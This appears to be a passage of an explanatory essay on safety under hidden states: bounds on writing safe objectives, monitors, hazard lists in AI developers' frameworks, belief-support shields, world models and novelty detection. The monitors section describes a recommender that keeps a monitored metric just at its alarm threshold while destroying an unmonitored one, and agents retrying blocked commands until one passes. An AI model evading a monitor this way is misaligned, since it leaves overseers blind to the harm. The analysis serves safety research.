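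Safe outcomes may be very rare, since almost any random string of data would describe a world in chaos. But the length of a full description is a poor guide to how much information it takes to choose a safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, choosing a safe one takes about 7 bits, even if the full record fills terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are much more structured, and someone who objects to losing customer data on Monday, for example, will also object to losing it on Tuesday.

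Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, so attainability now refers to a whole group. They argue that it stays small, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

That assumption is doubtful for many safety problems. "Customer data intact" covers many outcomes that differ in their log entries. The storage agent could not produce one exact set of entries, but it can nearly always keep the data intact by leaving the volume alone. With an attainability of 0.9, the bound falls to 2.6 bits. The theorem then no longer shows that a safe objective is hard to write, though it may still be hard.

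The argument is clearer about where the danger comes from than about how much information would remove it. In this model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires an agent competent enough to reach extreme outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a suitable objective with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They leave open whether their conclusions apply to AI systems whose parameters are frozen before deployment, because these systems do not explicitly optimise an objective while they run.

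### Do these results apply to monitors?

Both sets of theorems concern an objective that the agent maximises, whereas a monitor only observes the agent. If neither the agent's training nor its planning takes the monitor into account, nothing shifts harm towards the features that the monitor leaves out. The monitor may still miss a hazard, but only one that its designers overlooked.

In the recommender example, suppose that a monitor stops the system when diversity falls below 4. If the system lowers diversity and well-being together, it stops with both at 4 and with revenue and engagement quality at 5.83. Utility is then 19.7, close to the best possible. The monitor never measured well-being, but watching diversity was enough because the two fell together.

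Now suppose the system works around the alarm. It keeps diversity at exactly 4, reduces well-being to zero and raises the other two attributes to 6.48. Utility is 17.0, which is still better than the 14.1 it reaches without a monitor. But the alarm never goes off, so if the loss of well-being is the catastrophe, the monitor has failed.

Whether the theorems apply to a monitor therefore depends on whether its verdicts influence the agent. Developers who penalise alarms during training make the monitor part of the objective, and retraining a model until the alarms stop has much the same effect. Verdicts can also influence an agent within a single task, if it tries variations of a blocked command until one gets through. A monitor that hides its verdicts from the agent avoids this last problem, but it can't block anything without revealing something about its list.

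The bound on information matters less for monitors than for objectives. An objective has to rank every outcome that a capable agent could reach, while a monitor has to judge only what the agent does or proposes. The theorem does not apply to a monitor that judges actions rather than outcomes. The monitor's task becomes comparable to the designer's only if the agent searches widely for plans that the monitor will accept.

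### Can anyone define harm completely?

Whoever writes a list of warning signs must also decide what counts as harm. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification can capture harm completely. A list of harmful acts fails because harm depends on context. Chemotherapy, for example, may help one patient and hurt another. Predicting harm is unreliable because some harms emerge years later. Fixed rules become outdated when people extend the concept of harm, for example to include emotional harm.

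Young also offers an information-theoretic argument. Let O be the true classification of every state as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), measures how much information it contains. Young's central theorem is that a specification always shares less than H(O) bits of information with O. In the proof sketch, Young argues that harm is external to the specification, so O contains information that the specification lacks.

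The argument depends largely on what "external" means. If it only means "defined somewhere else", the conclusion does not follow, because a monitor can store a perfect copy of something defined elsewhere, such as a company's record of which volumes production uses. If it means "containing something that the specification lacks", the premise already contains the conclusion. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

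People disagree about what harm means, which is a better reason for doubt. Young's example is a medical system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Some people would minimise total harm, and others the worst harm to any individual. Observing the patients more closely does not settle the question. Young notes the objection that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every domain.

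This disagreement matters less for the most extreme risks, because almost everyone would call human extinction a harm. But a monitor's designers could not use a better definition of harm to work out which events could lead to it.

### Where fixed lists work

A fixed list works well when the hazards are known and stable and do not adapt to it. For example, aircraft warn pilots about stalls and nearby terrain because investigators have traced many crashes to these causes, and engineers know which measurements give early warning. These hazards do not become harder to detect once aircraft have alarms for them.

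The Tempe crash is also some evidence for lists. The Volvo had a factory-installed safety system that could brake for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. Uber's software switched this system off whenever it was driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB notes that these simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they still suggest that a short list linked directly to the brakes could have prevented a crash that a more elaborate system failed to prevent. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during self-driving tests.

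### Tracked risks in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI companies use lists to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has Tracked Categories for established risks and Research Categories for less developed ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a risk must meet: being plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

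Tracking only measurable risks is practical, since a company cannot set a threshold for something it cannot test. But a severe hazard can then stay off the list because nobody knows how to measure it, and that is when a partly hidden state is most dangerous.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, describes three main categories of capability, including biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI responds when a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in a category. According to the critique, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

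OpenAI's Astra reached that level in September 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that it was the first of the company's models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says this designation requires stronger safeguards. The list worked here because the company had named the hazard and defined a threshold before the model reached it.

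Developers also revise their lists. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. That May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

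Finding new entries for a list is harder than tracking existing ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 10% for how it adds novel risks discovered after deployment. The framework allowed the company to start tracking a new capability but did not require it to investigate unexpected findings. The evaluation recommended that any sign of a novel risk trigger a new analysis, which would also cover how that risk affects those already on the list. This assessment came before OpenAI's 2026 changes.

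Programs that monitor running AI models also rely on lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety models that check conversations against categories of hazards, and names robust classification as a primary challenge. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents one such monitor, with 28 default categories that operators can extend, narrow or replace while it is running.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a monitor that always classifies a risk by where it came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed, but the specific categories vary with the setting. The designers chose this because detailed risks change too quickly for a single static list. With either monitor, the storage company could quickly add court orders to its list, but somebody would first have to realise that court orders matter.

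## What can be guaranteed when every hidden state is listed in advance?

Suppose the storage company's engineers have listed every state a volume can be in, every possible result of each action, and every state that counts as a disaster. The only thing the agent doesn't know is which state it is in now. A shield can then guarantee that the agent never reaches a listed unsafe state. However, computing the shield can take exponential time, and the shield may block useful actions forever.

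### How a belief-support shield works

A belief-support shield tracks which states are still possible and ignores how likely each one is. In the version that Carr and colleagues describe, it involves three operations:

1. After every action and observation, the shield updates the support by the rule described earlier.
2. Before the agent starts, a program works out which supports are safe. It lists all possible supports and crosses out those that contain an unsafe state. It then crosses out any support in which every available action might lead to a crossed-out support, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining supports make up the winning region.
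3. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if every support that could follow it lies in the winning region.

The true state is always in the support, because the update removes only states that are inconsistent with what the agent did and observed. If the first support is in the winning region, permitted actions keep every later support there. No support in the region contains an unsafe state, so the agent never enters an unsafe state.

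The program has to repeat the crossing-out because a state can be harmless now but lead unavoidably to harm. Suppose the agent can schedule a deletion for midnight and nobody can cancel it. At 11 p.m., a shared volume awaiting deletion is intact, but no action can save it. The program therefore crosses out every support containing that state, and the shield blocks the scheduling command. If the agent could cancel the deletion, the shield would permit the command. Just before midnight, it would then block every action except cancelling, unless the agent had ruled out that the volume was shared.

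### The storage agent behind a shield

A small model of the storage example has four states: isolated, shared, safely deleted, and production data lost. Only the last is unsafe. The four states form 15 possible supports, 8 of which contain the unsafe state. The other 7 are all in the winning region because the agent can always leave the volume alone.

The agent starts with the support "isolated or shared". Deleting the volume could lose production data, so the shield blocks the deletion. Suppose the agent has an inspection command that is never wrong. If the command finds no production service, only "isolated" remains and the shield permits the deletion. If the command finds one, only "shared" remains and the deletion stays blocked.

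The inspection command described earlier also gave a clean report for 10% of shared volumes, so "shared" stays in the support no matter how many clean reports the agent receives. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion would not change this, because the agent needs an observation that could never occur if the volume were shared. If every check can be wrong in this way, the deletion stays blocked permanently.

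The storage agent can at least do nothing, but some agents have no action that is guaranteed to be safe. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), the support shield blocked almost every run of a simulated aircraft from the first step. The aircraft had to follow the centre line of a taxiway, but its camera system sometimes misjudged its position. The possible positions required conflicting actions, so the winning region was empty.

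### A plan that is safe either way

An agent does not always have to discover the hidden fact. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pass through a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets only one reading of its height, from a beacon that is always either 1 too high or 1 too low, and it never finds out which.

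The robot can still cross safely. It remembers the reading, adds each of its later movements, and steers until the total is 1.5. Its true height is then either 0.5 or 2.5, and each of these is inside a door. If it remembered only that its height was somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, it could not rule out hitting the wall between the doors.

Heights are continuous, so a program cannot list all the supports in this example. Pan and colleagues built a tool, Verena, that first determines what the agent needs to remember and then searches for safe actions based on that memory. It solved 29 of 30 problems with infinitely many states and actions, by finding a safe strategy or proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds.

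The storage company could look for a similar plan. Suppose it accepts losing a shared volume if a backup survives, because engineers can restore the data. It redefines the unsafe state as "production data lost and no backup left" and gives the agent a backup command that reliably reports success. In the new model, backing up the volume and then deleting it is safe whether or not production shares the volume, so the shield permits the deletion.

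Suppose the hosting provider stores backups on the same volume as the data, and the model omits this fact. Deleting a shared volume then destroys both the data and the backup, but the model contains no transition from "shared, with a backup" to "no copy left". The shield therefore permits the deletion, and the company loses its data. The calculation is correct, and so is the report that a backup existed, but the guarantee covers only the transitions in the model, which don't include this one.

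Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may violate its safety requirement if the model's graph of transitions differs from the real one. When the requirement is to avoid unsafe states, only missing transitions are dangerous, because extra ones make the shield more cautious. An engineer who was unsure where the backups were could have added a transition in which they disappear with the volume, and the shield would have blocked the deletion. But the engineer would have had to think of that possibility, and adding every conceivable transition would make the shield block almost everything the agent could do.

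### Why the probabilities make no difference

The shield's calculations depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A path to disaster has a finite number of steps, so if each step has a probability above zero, the whole path does too. If no such path exists, the probability of disaster is exactly zero. Lowering a transition's probability from 5% to 0.001% therefore doesn't affect the shield, but lowering it to zero may, because that could remove the only path to disaster.

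Engineers rarely know exact probabilities, but Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) point out in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that analysis of what happens with probability 1 is robust to errors in them. The storage company needs to know only that production might share this volume, not that production shares 5% of the company's volumes.

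However, the shield cannot take favourable odds into account. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent must wait for a hidden change before it commits to an action. Suppose production is moving off a shared volume and has a 50% chance of finishing in any given hour, but nothing tells the agent when it has finished. After 20 hours, the chance that production still needs the volume is about one in a million. By waiting longer, the agent can make this chance as small as it likes, but never zero. The support therefore still contains "shared", and a support shield would never permit the deletion.

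### What a computer can decide

Before building a shield, an engineer may want to know whether any safe policy exists. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) collects the answers for models with finitely many states.

| Can some policy stay safe forever... | If the agent sees the state | If it sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
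| with probability 1? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| with any probability above 0? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| with at least a given probability, such as 99%? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete means that an algorithm can always find the answer in exponential time, but no algorithm can find it in polynomial time for every model. The exponential time comes from the number of possible supports, which is about a million for a model with 20 states and about 1.1 quadrillion for one with 50, although many of them may never arise.

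The safe policy itself may also need an enormous memory. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove this with an agent that is in one of several loops but cannot tell which. The loops' lengths are the first few prime numbers, and each loop has a different action that is fatal at its last position. The agent can choose an action that is safe in every loop until it reaches a step when it would be at the last position whichever loop it is in. Then it must use a special action that would be fatal at any other time. To recognise that step, it has to count up to the product of all the lengths. With ten loops there are only 129 positions, but the product is about 6.5 billion.

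At each step in this example, the agent also has a 50% chance of leaving its loop and starting again, so the chance of counting even to 100 without interruption is about 1.6 in 10³⁰. Most of the memory is for situations that will practically never occur, but a guarantee of probability 1 has to cover them.

The threshold question in the last row of the table is harder still. It is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model, however long it runs, though it may be answerable for a particular model. Approximation does not solve the problem in general. Even if an engineer knows that either some policy reaches a goal with a probability of at least 99% or no policy does so with a probability above 1%, no algorithm can always tell which is true.

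Limiting the agent's memory makes threshold questions decidable only if the limit is a fixed number. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol note that these questions remain undecidable for policies with finite memory of unspecified size. Asadi and colleagues report that, with a fixed amount of memory, deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 is NP-complete. The threshold version is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Both problems are decidable, but a negative answer does not rule out that a policy with more memory could succeed.

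### What a time limit makes possible

Threshold questions also become decidable if the agent stops after a fixed number of steps. It then has finitely many deterministic policies, and choosing among them at random cannot improve on the best one. A program can in principle calculate the probability of disaster for each policy. But doing this one by one is a huge task, since with three actions, two observations and ten steps there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ policies.

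A calculation over a limited time can also answer some questions about an unlimited one. If no policy can stay safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99%, then none can stay safe forever with that probability. A policy that meets this target for 1,000 steps may still miss it over an unlimited time, because risk may keep accumulating. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, observe that the probability of eventual failure is often 1, including for a taxiing aircraft, and therefore use finite horizons.

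*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee for a whole mission from one that holds separately at each moment. The second is much weaker because small risks add up over a mission, as they did over the storage agent's 100 deletions. It is therefore important to check which kind a finite guarantee is.

Shields that tolerate some risk have a further problem, even when the full state is observed. A common type of probabilistic shield blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that such a shield does not guarantee any overall level of safety, because the risks it permits can add up. They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk below a chosen limit and allow every acceptable policy.

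A version of their example shows why. A coin toss decides whether an agent will work on volume A or volume B. Deleting either would certainly lose data, and the company accepts at most a 50% chance of loss. An agent that would delete only A or only B is within the limit, but one that would delete whichever volume it was given is not. When an agent is about to delete A, the shield has no way to determine what that agent would have done with B. To guarantee the limit, the shield must either block the deletion or follow a rule, fixed in advance, of always blocking the deletion of B.

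Heck and colleagues construct shields that make such choices in advance. Starting from a log of past actions, the shield permits more policies until adding another would break the limit. In their experiments, these shields were safe and much more permissive than other safe shields, but they could require large logs.

### Splitting a large model into smaller ones

Carr and colleagues address the exponential growth in computation by dividing the model. They split a grid into quadrants and compute a separate shield for each. Each submodel also includes the squares just across its border, so that its shield can determine whether leaving the quadrant is safe. While the agent runs, each shield checks the part of the support in its own quadrant, and the agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it.

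They tested this in four simulated environments. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with hidden traps and observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors must avoid obstacles and not run out of energy. In Evade, the agent escapes from a faster robot, and in Intercept it tries to catch one. For each environment, the table gives the largest version for which a single shield was feasible, followed by the next larger one. Computations timed out after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

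| Environment and size | States in whole model | Time for single shield | States in submodel | Total time for split shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade 10 | 16,391 | Timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
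| Intercept 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a shield takes to compute. A single shield for Obstacle took four times as long as one for Evade, although Evade had 40 times as many states. Nearly all the squares in Obstacle look the same, which leaves many more combinations of them possible.

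Carr and colleagues claim that splitting makes it possible to compute shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger. The sizes in the table support a smaller gain, between 1.6 and 5.1 times as many states. Carr and colleagues also computed split shields for a still larger version of Evade, but they did not report the size of the whole model because it was too large.

Agents without a shield violated the safety requirement 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Agents with either kind of shield never violated it. This follows from the proof when the simulator and the shield use the same model, so it confirms that the software works but does not test the model. The shields also helped the agents succeed, which is a more informative result. After training, 95% of shielded runs succeeded, compared with 40% of unshielded runs. During training, the success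 rate was 75% with split shields and 90% with a single shield.

The largest of these models has tens of thousands of states. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, described tool support for POMDPs as in its infancy. Their competition compared tools on only three POMDP benchmark problems.

### When a neural network does the observing

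Many robots observe the world through a camera and a neural network that estimates the state from each image. Nobody can write down exactly which images each state might produce. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the network return a set of possible states rather than a single estimate. The method uses labelled images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for new images drawn from the same distribution. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

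They tested the shield on the taxiing problem with a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft. The robot had five possible positions relative to the centre line and three possible headings, for a total of 15 states. They collected 5,500 images and used 60% to train the network and 15% to choose the size of the sets. They then calculated the results for runs of up to 30 steps with coverage of 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

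Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also made the sets larger, so the robot was more likely to get stuck, meaning that no action was acceptable in every state in the set. With 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that relied on the network's single estimate, but it completed fewer when coverage was higher. A stuck robot could stop or call a human, but the experiment did not include this.

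With 95% coverage per image, the chance that all 30 sets contained the true state would be only 21% if the errors were independent. With 99.5% coverage, it would be 86%. The images may also differ from those used to set the size of the sets, because the shield affects how the robot moves and therefore what it sees. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues do not prove a safety guarantee for robots with imperfect perception.

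They do prove a guarantee for robots that always know their state and never get stuck. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This limit offers little assurance over long runs. With a λ of 10%, the strictest value in their experiment, it reaches 96% after 30 steps.

The conformal shield ignores earlier images and treats all the states in a set alike. Scarbro and Mangal's 2026 method uses both the history and the probabilities of the states. It estimates how often the network confuses each pair of states, with a margin of error, and then calculates a range of beliefs instead of a single belief. The shield permits an action only if it is probably safe under every belief in the range.

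In the storage example, suppose tests show only that the inspection command gives a clean report for 5% to 20% of shared volumes and 97% to 99% of isolated ones. After a clean report, the probability that a volume named "staging" is shared is between 0.16% and 0.65%. A shield with a 1% limit would permit the deletion, and one with a 0.5% limit would block it. The support shield would block it at any error rate above zero.

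Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on the taxiing problem, using 200 simulated runs of 20 steps for each setting. The table shows each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History, with exact error rates assumed | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| History, with a range of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

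Using a range of error rates gave the best result, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of the runs. In a separate comparison using the earlier study's image data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the new shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield failed less often mainly because it got stuck in most runs.

The new method also has a formal guarantee. If every permitted action has at least a 95% chance of being safe, a run of 20 steps has at least a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of staying safe. The observed rate was 66%. Guaranteeing 99% for 20 steps would require each action to have about a 99.95% chance of being safe, and the shield would then block far more actions. The calculation also assumes the aircraft's movements are known exactly. Only the camera's error rates are estimated from data, and the guarantee no longer holds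 if fog or a dirty lens pushes them outside the estimated range.

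## What does a learned model of the world leave out?

Engineers can list the states of a storage volume, but not those of a kitchen or a whole company's computer systems. For these, they can train a world model on recordings of what an agent did and observed, and the model learns a description of the state. That description may leave out a hazard that the recordings never revealed.

A typical model has three parts. An encoder compresses recent observations, such as camera images, into a set of numbers called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A safety classifier, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, estimates how dangerous a latent state is. Training adjusts all three parts until their outputs match the recorded data, and developers don't choose in advance what each number in the latent state represents.

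In the hand-written storage model, "shared" was a listed state, so the agent could give it a probability and lower that probability after an inspection. Now suppose the company trains a world model on its command logs, which omit outages because another system records them. Distinguishing shared volumes from isolated ones would not improve any prediction about the logs, so training does not encourage the model to learn the distinction. The model then has no probability of "shared" for an inspection to change. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call a listed variable with an uncertain value a known unknown, and a variable missing from the latent state an unknown unknown.

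A model can learn about a hazard that is not immediately visible. If outage reports reached the logs an hour after each bad deletion, a model with memory could learn to predict them. But a model may also drop information that its data contain. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, gives the example of MuZero, which learns only what it needs to plan for reward and does not reconstruct its observations. Such a model can represent two histories the same way if they lead to the same reward, even if only one of them contains a danger.

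### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim and colleagues used a real robot arm to test the effect of missing information. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person raising and lowering the arm by remote control. For each model they then trained a safety filter, which overrides the robot's normal controller when it predicts danger. The normal controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time.

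With the filter that used infrared images, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour-only filter, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20. Wax can be too hot before it looks any different. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not reveal whether the robot is violating the safety constraint at that moment.

On average, the colour-only filter took over before the wax reached the limit, though at widely varying temperatures. It then usually left the pan where it was, because the model it was built on poorly represented how lifting the pan affects the danger. When Kim and colleagues gave that model a recording of the arm lifting the pan, it wrongly predicted that this would end in overheating.

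In one simulation, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot area, but its colour image shows burn marks only after it leaves. A filter that used only colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. A filter with infrared images drove it off in time.

In the second task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling. A camera can easily detect a spill but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, because the failure is observable once it happens but hard to forecast. In 50 trials with a full bottle, they compared a colour-only model with one that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. For more than half of the action chunks (short planned sequences of movement) that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability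 below 20%. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

The hidden contents do not fully explain why the colour-only model's risk estimates were too low. The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings, so a well-calibrated model that could not tell whether the bottle was empty should put the risk of a steep tilt near 50%.

### Measuring whether observations reveal a hazard

Developers would like to find such gaps before they deploy a robot. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between the observations and the safety label, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

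I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the label, "safe" or "unsafe", and X is the observation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after it. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation is uninformative, to 1, when it determines the label. To estimate the score, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound on the score, so a low estimate could also mean that the classifier missed information that was there.

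| Task and measure | Colour | Infrared or touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, mutual information score | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax, classifier accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Rice, mutual information score | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |
| Rice, classifier accuracy | 99.4% | 83.8% | 99.5% |

The accuracy for colour images of the wax is high, at 87%, only because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images count equally, accuracy falls to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The problem is clearer from the mutual information score, which is 0.221.

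For the rice, colour images give little warning of a spill, but they score 0.962 because the label records whether rice has already spilled, which a camera can detect. To find a gap in prediction, Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared its forecasts with what happened. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 98.2% for the colour-only model and 98.5% for the model with touch. But when the two models disagreed, the colour-only model was right about a quarter of the time.

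Both tests require someone to have already identified and labelled the hazard. The labels for overheated wax came from the infrared camera, which the colour-only robot lacked. The storage company had to establish which volumes production used before it could measure how well its tool outputs reveal sharing.

### Two remedies and what they cost

The obvious way to fix an estimation gap is to add a sensor, but Kim and colleagues found that the robot may need it only during training. They gave a model only colour images as input and trained it to predict the matching infrared images as well. With a filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

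The training improved the model's forecasts of the effects of actions, but it did not make the images more informative, and the mutual information score was still only 0.15. Lifting the pan reduces the danger however hot the wax is, so the filter could choose the right action without knowing the temperature. But it could not judge when to act, and it tended to lift the pan earlier than the filter with a live infrared camera.

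To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues changed the level of predicted risk at which the robot stops. They recorded 50 spills and used conformal prediction, the calibration method described in the previous section, to choose a limit that would let through about 12% of spills. This limit was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the colour-only model, which had rated so many real spills as unlikely. They then tested each model in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

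| How often the robot poured | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, causing a spill | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, harmless | 18% | 60% |

The two models were equally safe, but the colour-only robot refused 82% of harmless pours. It poured from empty bottles hardly more often than from full ones, so it was safe mostly because it rarely poured.

This calibration is practical because spilled rice is easy to clean up, but developers cannot collect 50 examples of a catastrophic outcome to set a limit. The guarantee also depends on new trials resembling the recorded ones, so it would not cover, for example, a bottle that leaks without being tilted.

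### Can a monitor recognise the unforeseen?

A monitor might detect that a situation is unfamiliar without identifying what is dangerous about it. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, aims to do this by testing whether an observation comes from the same source as the training data. It needs no labelled examples of hazards.

A world model can help detect changes in the world because its predictions should get worse when the world changes. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had a trained model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what the sensors recorded. When they tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow joint, the average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. When they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, the error rose sharply, then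 returned to normal as the aircraft regained its balance.

Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average prediction error, although individual measurements often revealed them. They also stress that the method detects abnormal situations without interpreting them. A large error could come from a gust of wind, a broken motor or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different response. The error also appears only after a prediction has failed, which is soon enough to steady a quadcopter but too late to stop an agent from deleting a volume.

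Someone also has to decide how large an error justifies an alarm. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a rule that flags any error more than three standard deviations from a rolling average. If errors followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 0.27% of measurements when nothing had changed. At ten measurements a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour. The rule can also miss a fault that develops slowly, because the rolling average rises along with the error.

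Other recent systems look for different signs of failure. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other. It also asks a vision-language model whether a video shows progress, which can catch a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses novelty detection before the robot acts, so that the planner avoids actions whose predicted results look unlike the training data. This significantly improved an existing world model's performance.

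*SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors calibrated only on familiar conditions may warn late or not at all when the scene or the wording of an instruction changes. Its own detector, trained on deliberately altered scenes and instructions, was more reliable. But designers have to choose the alterations, so they still have to list some of the hazards in advance.

### Why novelty is hard to define and danger can look familiar

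Many detectors reuse a network that developers trained for another purpose, such as sorting images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such training does not require the network to learn what distinguishes new things from familiar ones. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard detector based on these features scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

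Some detectors instead treat an uncertain classification as a sign of novelty. They may flag a blurred cat because it is hard to classify, and miss a dog, even if dogs are new to the model, because it is confidently classified as a cat. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on unusual images did not remove this mismatch between uncertainty and novelty. Selecting the most informative features improved one detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of novelty worked worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

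Theoretical work describes more precisely when novel inputs can be detected. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that detection is impossible under several sets of conditions, but add that some of these may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty in every case, even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and novel inputs.

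Detecting novel inputs becomes learnable if the designer knows that a minimum distance separates them from familiar ones. The detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a familiar example. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs and never a novel one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because common test data happen to have helpful properties of this kind.

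A hidden danger behind a familiar observation has no such separation. A court order to preserve a storage volume, for example, leaves the volume's name, size and list of services as they were, so even a perfect novelty detector would find nothing new. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which concerns anomalies in series of texts, states the general limit:

chance of an alarm ≤ false-alarm rate + chance that the observations include something the anomaly changed

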